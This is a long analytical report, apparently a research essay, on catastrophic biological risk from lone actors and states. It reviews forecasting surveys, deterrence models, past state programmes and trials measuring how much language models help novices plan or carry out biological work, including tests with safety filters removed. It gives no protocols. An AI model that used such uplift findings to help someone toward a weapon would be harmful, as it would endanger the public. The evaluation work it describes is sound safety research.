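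Several of these inputs draw on the survey of experts and superforecasters mentioned earlier, which Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute conducted for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They asked respondents how likely people were to cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in a single year. The median expert said 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI reached any of several levels of ability. Respondents considered thirteen such possibilities, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In one, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, which raised the median expert's estimate to 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers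 and orders.

One of the conditions that would raise the survey's risk estimate to 1.5% was an AI system matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, could already do it. By the winter of 2025–26, NTI reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on the test. The institute thinks AI has probably met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

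Taken literally, this means the median expert should now put the risk at 1.5% a year, but a later survey suggests otherwise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys are not cleanly comparable because they questioned mostly different people. One plausible explanation is that the first group took a high score as a sign that AI would be equally useful at the laboratory bench, while the second group had seen AI achieve the high score without much evidence that it was.

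The second group overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them to predict a trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI. The forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete all three, but only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than among those without it. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

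The forecasters who had seen the result expected novices with AI to reach 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the group without AI stayed near its original 6.6%, the gain in 2030 would be about four percentage points, well short of the ten in Righetti's scenario. The tasks are also only part of making a virus. Forecasters' record gives little reason for confidence in either direction, because they were years too slow on the virology test and far too optimistic about the laboratory. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

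The forecasters also expected a given gain in skill to add less to the total risk than Righetti's results might suggest. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if AI made novices five times as likely to complete the tasks. The question covered every way people might cause an outbreak, including laboratory accidents, and many of these don't depend on novices' skill. If a third of the total risk came from novices and that third rose fivefold, the total would rise by about the same proportion as the forecasters' estimate. The forecasters did not break down the risk this way, but their answer is what one would expect if most of it came from other sources.

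### One scenario among many

Righetti's baseline of 0.15% for lone actors and the survey's 0.3% for human-caused epidemics come from different people answering different questions. The survey also covered organised groups and states, and its threshold was 100,000 deaths instead of 10,000. Righetti suggests that accidents may explain part of the gap between the figures. The figures therefore don't show that lone actors account for half the risk, and subtracting one from the other would not give an estimate for the remaining actors.

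The model therefore can't be used to rank lone actors against organised groups or states. Righetti calls the result closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at this level, because the same system could also help better-resourced groups or people seeking other weapons. If it did, lone actors' share of the total risk could fall even as the risk from them grew.

More data would not fully solve this problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of estimates of catastrophic AI risk is that analysts cannot list every event that needs a probability. It also warns against inferring future dangers only from past ones. Righetti's rates of intent come largely from past plots, and the death tolls come from natural epidemics, so both could miss an unprecedented kind of attacker or attack.

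Even within the chosen scenario, estimates become less certain the further they are from things people can count. The reviewers' typical 90% range spans about a factor of ten for the number of able people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Relative intent and relative harm per attack have the most influence on which group leads, and they are among the factors for which Righetti had to rely most on judgement.

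## States: the greatest capability, held back by deterrence

Governments can afford the laboratories, staff and years of testing that lone actors and most groups lack. Yet the only state known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1900 is Japan, which used them against China in the Second World War. The danger from states therefore depends less on their ability than on what restrains them and whether an agent could escape from a programme whose leaders never meant to use it.

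### What past programmes achieved

Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have had biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff, did not last long and never produced an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was the great exception. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts its workforce at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for the programme.

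The table sets Righetti's cost estimates beside what each programme achieved.

| Programme | Cost in today's money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | Large stocks of agents, no confirmed use in war |
| Iraq | $80 million | Made agents and put them into weapons, but did not use them in war |
| South Africa | $30 million | Small, covert attacks |
| Aum Shinrikyo | $60 million, including chemical weapons | No pathogen or toxin that Carus could confirm |

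Iraq and South Africa got further with biological agents than Aum Shinrikyo did, on budgets of the same order. Part of the reason may be that Aum's total includes spending on chemical weapons. But government scientists can also work for years without fearing the police. State backing seems to have mattered more than money, although three cases are too few to establish that.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely get the results they expect, however much they spend. The main obstacle is the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and seldom write down. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Book review* repeats an example from nuclear weapons, in which the US Department of Energy realised in the late 1990s that it no longer knew how to make a foam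 its warheads needed. Everyone who had made the foam had retired, and the department spent nine years and $70 million on a substitute.

Secrecy makes such knowledge harder to build and keep. Scientists can't discuss their work with colleagues elsewhere, and senior officials can't easily check what their subordinates report. In authoritarian programmes, researchers may also invent results to avoid punishment. Smithson reports that managers in the Soviet programme told new recruits not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and that few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute.

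But a programme can waste most of its money and still be extremely dangerous. The Soviet programme was inefficient but produced agents by the ton, according to an ISSF scholarly forum on the book.

The American programme, which ran from about 1943 to 1969, is harder to judge. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, it failed to produce a working weapon in 27 years. But Cross and Carus name the United States and the Soviet Union as the only countries that developed the means to spread agents on a large scale. The two accounts are compatible if a "working" weapon means one the armed forces were ready to rely on. American scientists made a lot of progress, but about a dozen agencies shared control of the programme and the military never made it a priority.

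### Which states have programmes now

The fullest public assessment is the U.S. State Department's (2025) April report on arms control compliance. According to Cross and Carus's summary, the report concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It is less definite about China, reporting activities that raise concerns about compliance.

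Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the report's description of North Korea's effort as "dedicated" and "national-level", and adds that the country has had some capability since at least the 1960s. The concerns about China include its military research on biology and toxins, for which its armed forces are using AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Kyiv Security Forum's summary of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment also names Russia, China and North Korea in connection with chemical and biological weapons.

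Even if all four countries have programmes, the total is well below the peak of ten in the late 1970s. However, the number of programmes is a poor guide to their size. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a Russian effort to modernise its chemical and biological weapons programmes, which includes building a maximum-containment laboratory at a military virology site. Such a laboratory could also be used for defensive research, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its work was offensive or defensive.

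These assessments could be badly wrong in either direction. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and had little idea of the extent of Japan's. In the last years of the Cold War, American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. The first high-level defector left the Soviet programme in 1989, about 18 years after a secret decree established it in its modern form.

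### Why a state would hold back

Deterrence works on a government when its victim can identify it as the attacker, when it has something to lose, and when it expects the victim or the victim's allies to retaliate. If any of these conditions fails badly enough, deterrence fails too, because they multiply:

expected loss from attacking = chance of identification × chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation + blowback

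In the table below, a government would gain 10 units from an attack. All the numbers are invented, and blowback is set to zero for now.

| Situation | Chance of identification | Chance of retaliation | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure government, clear evidence | 90% | 80% | 100 | 72 |
| Evidence unclear | 10% | 80% | 100 | 8 |
| Government about to fall | 90% | 80% | 10 | 7.2 |
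| Victim unable to strike back | 100% | 5% | 100 | 5 |

Only the secure government facing clear evidence has more to lose than to gain.

Unlike retaliation, blowback does not depend on anyone identifying the attacker, because a contagious agent can spread back across the border regardless. If blowback would mean a loss of 20 units, the expected loss from attacking rises to 28 when the evidence is unclear and 25 when the victim can't strike back, so holding back is the better choice in both cases. The government about to fall may still attack. If it has only a tenth as much left to lose, blowback adds just 2 units, bringing its expected loss to 9.2.

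Cross and Carus think the uncontrolled spread of Covid-19 has probably made governments even less willing to release a contagious agent. The risk of blowback is a much weaker deterrent for agents that do not spread from person to person, which most state programmes have preferred.

Treaties and norms may also deter states. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that it has 189 parties but no independent inspectors. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign it, in 1972, while expanding its own biological weapons programme.

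Cross and Carus give norms a secondary role. They argue that states mostly avoid biological weapons because the weapons have little military use, and that governments readily sign treaties giving up weapons that seem useless. As evidence, they note that challenges to the norms have grown without any increase in the number of programmes. They disagree with scholars who attribute the restraint to a taboo, but they accept that norms have some influence, because nearly every state with such a programme wants to hide it.

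The treaty may also restrain states because making a programme illegal forces the work into the kind of secrecy that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found so damaging. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds that most people who worked on these weapons before 1975 have retired, so a state starting today would have to relearn much of what they knew. This argument applies less to Russia, where the work continued in secret until at least 1992.

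### Where deterrence fails

Cross and Carus think biological weapons are useful to states mainly because attacks are hard to trace and easy to deny. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas, usually without detection. An epidemic could also be hard to trace, as the continuing dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows. But an attack that killed millions would prompt a far more determined investigation than a single murder, and the attacker would have to keep the secret for decades. The chance of escaping blame therefore encourages small attacks more than catastrophic ones.

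Retaliation for small attacks can also be mild. In June 2026, more than two years after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died, the European Union imposed sanctions over his poisoning, according to Pandora Report. A government might conclude from this that it could get away with another assassination, but it could not safely assume the same about an attack on a city, because a nuclear power might respond with nuclear weapons.

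A government facing collapse is the most worrying case in theory, because it may have nothing left to protect, but the history is more reassuring. Germany had some biological research when it was losing the Second World War, but Hitler had forbidden offensive work. The Soviet Union broke up without using its programme, the largest ever built. The Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes ended largely because of changes of regime. These few cases can't rule out a different choice by a leader who wanted revenge, and a collapse may leave dangerous material and unpaid experts behind even if nobody orders an attack.

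Units within a state may also act without permission. The SS, the Nazi party's armed organisation, pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. Rhodesia's political leaders were complicit in their country's programme but went to great lengths to distance themselves from it. Threats against a government are a poor deterrent if it doesn't know what its subordinates are doing, or can plausibly deny knowing.

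Deterrence fails differently in Bostrom's "safe first strike", where a state has plenty to lose but may believe that attacking first is the best way to protect it. Both Cold War superpowers eventually had enough missile submarines and other protected forces to hit back after a surprise attack. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would survive largely unharmed, or at least believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. Even governments that wanted peace might attack, because each would fear that the other was about to.

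A low average rate of intent can be misleading for states, because the rate can rise for several of them at once. If one leader in a million wanted to launch a nuclear war, nine nuclear powers would give little cause for alarm. But when circumstances make an attack advantageous, ordinary leaders have a reason to order one. Lone actors' motives are much less likely to change together. Kempkey and colleagues warn that AI-enabled weapons could add to the danger by leaving people less time to decide in a crisis.

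A biological weapon would make a poor first strike, because people take days to fall ill and the victim's missiles would still work. Bostrom's argument therefore applies mainly to nuclear weapons, or to some future technology that could disarm an enemy.

### Proxies and war zones

A state can also try to avoid retaliation by arming a group. Kempkey and colleagues examine how military capability passes from states to non-state actors when fighters travel to war zones and learn there, or when governments deliberately supply proxies. Both routes can provide practical experience that a downloaded AI model lacks, such as using a weapon while someone is trying to stop you.

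Their evidence is mostly about drones. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group. But the group had made its own drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help played only a modest part. Members of Latin American cartels have also reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but that was before cartel members reportedly joined the legion, so the training can't explain the rise.

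Kempkey and colleagues judge that such transfers are likely to raise the success rate of attempts at catastrophic terrorism in the near term, and highly likely to do so as AI advances. They think an increase in the number of attempts is unlikely, because training improves skill but not motivation. They also think an increase in severity is unlikely for now, because the transfers involve conventional skills, but a "realistic possibility" if advanced AI capabilities start to spread the same way. They judge only the direction of change, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny.

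The transfers so far have involved human skill rather than AI capability, and making a biological weapon is much harder than flying a drone. A government also has good reasons not to give a proxy a pathogen that could start an epidemic. It would lose control over when and where the proxy used the weapon, investigators might trace the weapon back to the government, and the disease could reach its own people.

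These objections might not apply if a state failed, because no government would have to approve the transfer. Kempkey and colleagues quote a US National Academies report on nuclear terrorism, which concludes that terrorists would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. The same conditions would help an organised group that wanted a biological weapon, although biological material is easier to hide than nuclear material and a group would not always need a state to get it.

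### Accidents and unauthorised release

Andrew Snyder-Beattie argues in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* that states are more likely to kill a substantial fraction of humanity by losing control of a biological weapon than by using one. He thinks a state that had developed such a weapon would probably not use it deliberately, and compares the likelihood to that of intentional nuclear use. But weapons programmes have had many accidents, so he attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release.

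The Soviet work on smallpox supports part of this argument. Soviet leaders invested in smallpox as a weapon even though it is highly contagious and could have spread back to their own people. The plan Gorbachev approved in 1987 included more capacity to produce it. There is no evidence that they ever ordered an attack. Fear of blowback may therefore stop a state from using a contagious weapon but not from making one.

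The 1979 leak at Sverdlovsk is weaker support. It shows that a secret military facility can accidentally kill scores of people in a nearby city, and that its government may then conceal the cause. But the agent was anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended on its own. Other confirmed or suspected leaks have done very different amounts of harm. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a British medical school and killed one person. The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 infected millions, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, although nobody has shown that a weapons programme was involved.

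A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for accidents to make up 80% of the risk. The modern Soviet programme ran some 45 facilities for about 20 years, or about 900 facility-years, and had one known leak on the scale of Sverdlovsk. At that rate, a hypothetical state with five facilities would have such a leak about once in 180 years. The table shows accidents' share of the risk, assuming that those facilities held an agent capable of causing a catastrophe and that accidents and attacks did equal harm.

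| Yearly chance of deliberate use | If every leak becomes a catastrophe | If one leak in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 85% |

Accidents account for most of the risk if deliberate use is very rare or if leaks very often turn into catastrophes. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't settle how rare deliberate use is. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and there has been no known large-scale biological attack by a state since then. That record is compatible with a yearly chance of one in 30 or one in 30,000, because even an event with a 3.7% chance each year has about a 5% chance of not happening in 81 years.

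The chance of nuclear use also changes with events. According to US assessments quoted by the Belfer Center, the war in Ukraine has increased the risk of nuclear war. If deliberate biological attacks are about as likely as nuclear ones, their share of the risk should have risen too.

Secrecy adds to the uncertainty about accidents, as a recent case in Russia shows. A 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of an infection in the autumn of 2026. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the authorities initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts and that the World Health Organization was seeking an explanation. *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials ruled out pneumonic plague and denied any breach of safety rules, but had not named the cause almost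 two weeks after her death. Such institutes helped the Soviet weapons programme, but they also do ordinary public health work, and no public evidence links this death to weapons. If leaks usually go unreported, the true rate could be much higher than the one in the calculation.

Snyder-Beattie thinks the best counterargument to his own view is that a state that deliberately released a catastrophic agent would probably do so during a nuclear war, and the risk to humanity's survival may be greatest when both happen at once. Hospitals, governments and supply chains would already be failing, so the same disease could kill far more people. If accidents were four times as likely as deliberate attacks, they would account for 80% of expected harm if both did equal damage, but 44% if a deliberate attack did five times as much damage as an accident.

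How seriously to take this depends partly on what Soviet leaders intended, which experts dispute. Smithson describes their plans for using biological weapons as apocalyptic, while Cross and Carus say so little is known that the Soviet armed forces may have had no battlefield doctrine for them at all. If Smithson is right, the largest programme in history was preparing for the kind of war in which Snyder-Beattie's counterargument matters most.

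A lone actor can also carry out an unauthorised release. If Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the material came from a government laboratory, though a defensive one. Better control of staff and materials at such laboratories would reduce the risk from both states and lone actors.

### What AI changes for a state that already has experts

US intelligence agencies have begun to treat AI as a factor in every threat they track. Defense One (2026) notes that their latest annual assessment gives AI a much larger role than the previous two did, mostly as an influence on states and terrorist groups. AI could still have little effect on state biological programmes, because governments with expert teams have less room to improve than novices do.

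Cross and Carus doubt that new technology makes states want biological weapons. The life sciences have advanced enormously in recent decades while the number of state programmes has fallen. They attribute past decisions about these weapons to perceived usefulness, internal politics, threats and influential scientific advisers, who often had only vague ideas of what the weapons were for.

The Soviet case complicates their argument. By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and its commanders were losing interest in biological weapons. Smithson recounts that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that they should use the latest biotechnology to develop weapons. The modern programme followed in 1971. New technology gave Ovchinnikov a persuasive argument, though it did not make the decision inevitable. A scientist today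 could make a similar case for AI.

AI could speed up a programme by making up for some of the programme's inexperience, but a model's training data doesn't include skills that nobody has written down. Physical testing would still be slow and expensive. States can afford it, so faster design could help them more than it helps groups that would get stuck at testing.

Concealment may matter more. The Soviet programme employed up to 65,000 people and ran for about 18 years before its first high-level defection, a rate of roughly one per million person-years. At that rate, a programme with 100 staff would run for over ten thousand years before such a defector exposed it, though the comparison is crude because Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad. Most state programmes were already that small, so AI would not make them much easier to hide. The greater danger is that AI could let a government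 attempt a programme on the Soviet scale with far fewer people.

AI could also help to expose violations. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research body, argues that AI could help to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but that states and other actors could also use it to evade those checks. AI would improve verification only if governments agreed to share enough information for it to analyse.

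New agents would change the risk most if they changed what leaders wanted to do. A government that came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it could protect its own population would have less reason to fear blowback. In the invented example, a state that was hard to identify expected an attack to gain it 10 units and lose it 28, with 20 of the 28 coming from blowback. Cutting blowback to 1 unit would reduce the expected loss to 9, making the attack worthwhile even if it were no more likely to succeed.

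## The sceptical case that no class has yet gained much from AI

AI can change which class dominates the risk only if it helps would-be attackers in practice. Sceptics doubt that it has helped them much so far, but they make three separate claims:

- AI does not yet improve anyone's real chance of success with a mass-casualty weapon. Mauroni takes this view. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, come close to it in CTC Sentinel (2026), where they find little evidence that AI makes terrorists significantly more capable.
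- AI does help attackers, but mainly with conventional weapons. Ryan Brobst, an American defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that this is the likeliest way for AI to contribute to terrorist killings.
- AI helps people with some training more than it helps novices. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, think this may be so, because trained users ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong.

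Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, if AI doubled an expert's chance of making a weapon but did not help novices, Chan and colleagues would be right and Mauroni wrong.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence that AI adds little to hands-on laboratory work is the trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Its result surprised the forecasters Parry and colleagues questioned. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block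 dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest was in one core task, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded in that task with AI and 63% without, which was a statistically significant difference. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

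Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The model's direct estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, with a similarly wide range, whereas a 1.4-fold improvement at each of three steps would compound to nearly threefold.

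The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions were also easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not ask another person for help or study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

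### Why an average says little about the persistent few

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work. In Righetti's model, the few people who would persist for at least a year account for 63% of STEM graduates' expected successes. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about the least important would-be attackers, those who would give up after a month.

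An average can also hide a large gain for a small minority. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 novices, AI might greatly help 20 who are unusually persistent and not help the other 980.

| | People | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most novices | 980 | 49 (5%) | 49 (5%) |
| Persistent few | 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 53 (5.3%) | 65 (6.5%) |

In a trial with 77 such people in each group, about four would be expected to succeed without AI and five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But if only the persistent few would ever go as far as an attack, the number of people able to complete one would have quadrupled.

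Hong and colleagues looked for such a minority and found some evidence against it. AI did not help people with more biology experience or better reasoning scores any more than it helped others, and the heaviest users of the models did no better than the lightest. But they could run these checks on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. None of the checks measured willingness to spend a year on a project.

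Effects are hard to detect in any trial when successes are rare. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a very hard task from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Researchers would need roughly a thousand people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this tenfold increase.

### Novices at a computer

AI's benefits are much clearer in written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial behind the fourfold improvement mentioned at the start. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They had either the internet alone or the internet and models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions, and the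 other 47 each stayed in one.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The fourfold figure is a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when they answered alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

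The exception was an exercise in which every participant received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it 53%, which is not a meaningful difference. Much of AI's advantage elsewhere may therefore have come from finding the right source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, and some models refused to help.

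The two trials used many of the same models, so the difference between their results can't simply be due to better AI. If a lack of information stopped most novices, help that more than tripled their accuracy on test questions should have produced a clear gain in the laboratory too. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason it didn't is that experts write the test questions and describe the problem in technical terms, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

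The laboratory participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Written plans for an attack

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published an exercise in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks on paper, with or without AI models from the summer of 2023. The exercise found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Those models are now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

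Anthropic's findings a year later were more worrying. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The nearest published figures come from a trial in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without AI, and those written with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

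A score 2.5 times as high does not make an attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If a plan must get ten things right, it fails whether it gets three or eight of them right. The plan with eight right could still be much more useful to someone prepared to find and correct its two mistakes.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger test for Amazon, using an unnamed model that the company had not yet released. They recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only internet search, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. In the biological scenario, which 139 people worked on, a lone attacker with $7,500 aimed to cause at least 100 casualties.

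Only the radiological plans met the researchers' standard for material uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and its filters, and a second test found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. In biology, the specialists judged the model's teaching to be at expert level in 19% of the plans written or revised with AI. Yet they put the average chance of delivering the weapon at about 7%, and the chance of mass casualties at under 3%. (Each figure is the lowest of several averages.)

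Uplift counted as material only if a measure improved by at least a tenth of its full scale for both new and revised plans. For an estimated probability, that is ten percentage points. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't rule out smaller gains. The estimated probability for biological plans averaged 7%, so it could not have been ten points above any baseline, and even a rise from 1% to 7% would have failed the test. Measures of accuracy and completeness could still have met the standard, but they didn't.

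A newer and much smaller trial has a different weakness, in that most participants scored zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes 20 novices who spent five hours planning the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Nine of the ten who used an early version of Reflection's Beam model scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model.

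Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The scores suggest that most people can't produce a good plan in an afternoon with either model. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial can't show whether the models helped more than ordinary search would have. It was better suited to Reflection's narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the risk Kimi already poses.

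### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that screen for requests for help with biological weapons and block the answers. Amodei says the filters make up close to 5% of the running costs of some models.

A sceptic might object that Anthropic acted on small trials of written plans, before anyone had shown that AI helped in a laboratory. Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, defends early action in a commentary for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build, and a company that waited for a trial to show a danger would only then start building them. Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Active Site trial took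 four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks.

Safeguards also make the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks harder to interpret. If filters stop people from getting dangerous help, the lack of attacks is weak evidence of what the same models could do without filters. But the filters of 2025 may not have stopped much. About 90% of the participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

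### Tacit knowledge

Mauroni argues that even a model without safeguards could supply only part of what a biological weapon requires. He grants that AI could help with three of the five requirements he takes from Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons. Those three concern working with an organism that the attacker already has. He argues that obtaining a dangerous strain and spreading it would remain big obstacles. An angry loner could also buy a gun instead of attempting a biological attack, which would require him to keep the plan secret and avoid poisoning himself.

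These obstacles keep the total risk low, but if AI triples the chance of completing all the other steps, the chance of a successful attack still triples.

The more general argument is that a chatbot trained on text can't pass on tacit knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found so important in state programmes. Simpler weapons depend on it too. Broekaert and Clarke recount in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's car bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of the engineers who knew how to build them had died.

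Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things. An unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that many people can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who take part each year in an international competition to engineer organisms.

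The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depended on tacit skill. But only about one in 17 participants completed the whole core sequence, even with the equipment provided. The students in the competition are also a weak comparison for a lone attacker, because they have teammates and teachers and don't need to hide.

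A later analysis of the same trial suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one core task that began with choices people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this point as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show that they had failed at the physical lab work.

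According to their notebooks, 31 of the 60 people worked from a wrong choice in their last attempt, often after a model gave them incorrect advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If everyone had received good advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

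Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. This weakens the case that tacit skill is a permanent barrier, but better advice would still have to improve novices' work, and the 2025 trial showed how uncertain that is.

Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI systems planned routine laboratory work and directed robots to carry it out. For now, this mostly helps people who already have access to such equipment, which favours institutions over individuals working alone.

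### What terrorists choose to use

Writing in CTC Sentinel, Glazzard and his colleagues say they think terrorists look for tools that are cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. Their example is a Swiss pocket parking timer, which the Provisional IRA used in bombs. AI is cheap and accessible, and they accept that it makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient. But they have seen little evidence of anyone turning a chatbot's answer into a new method of attack.

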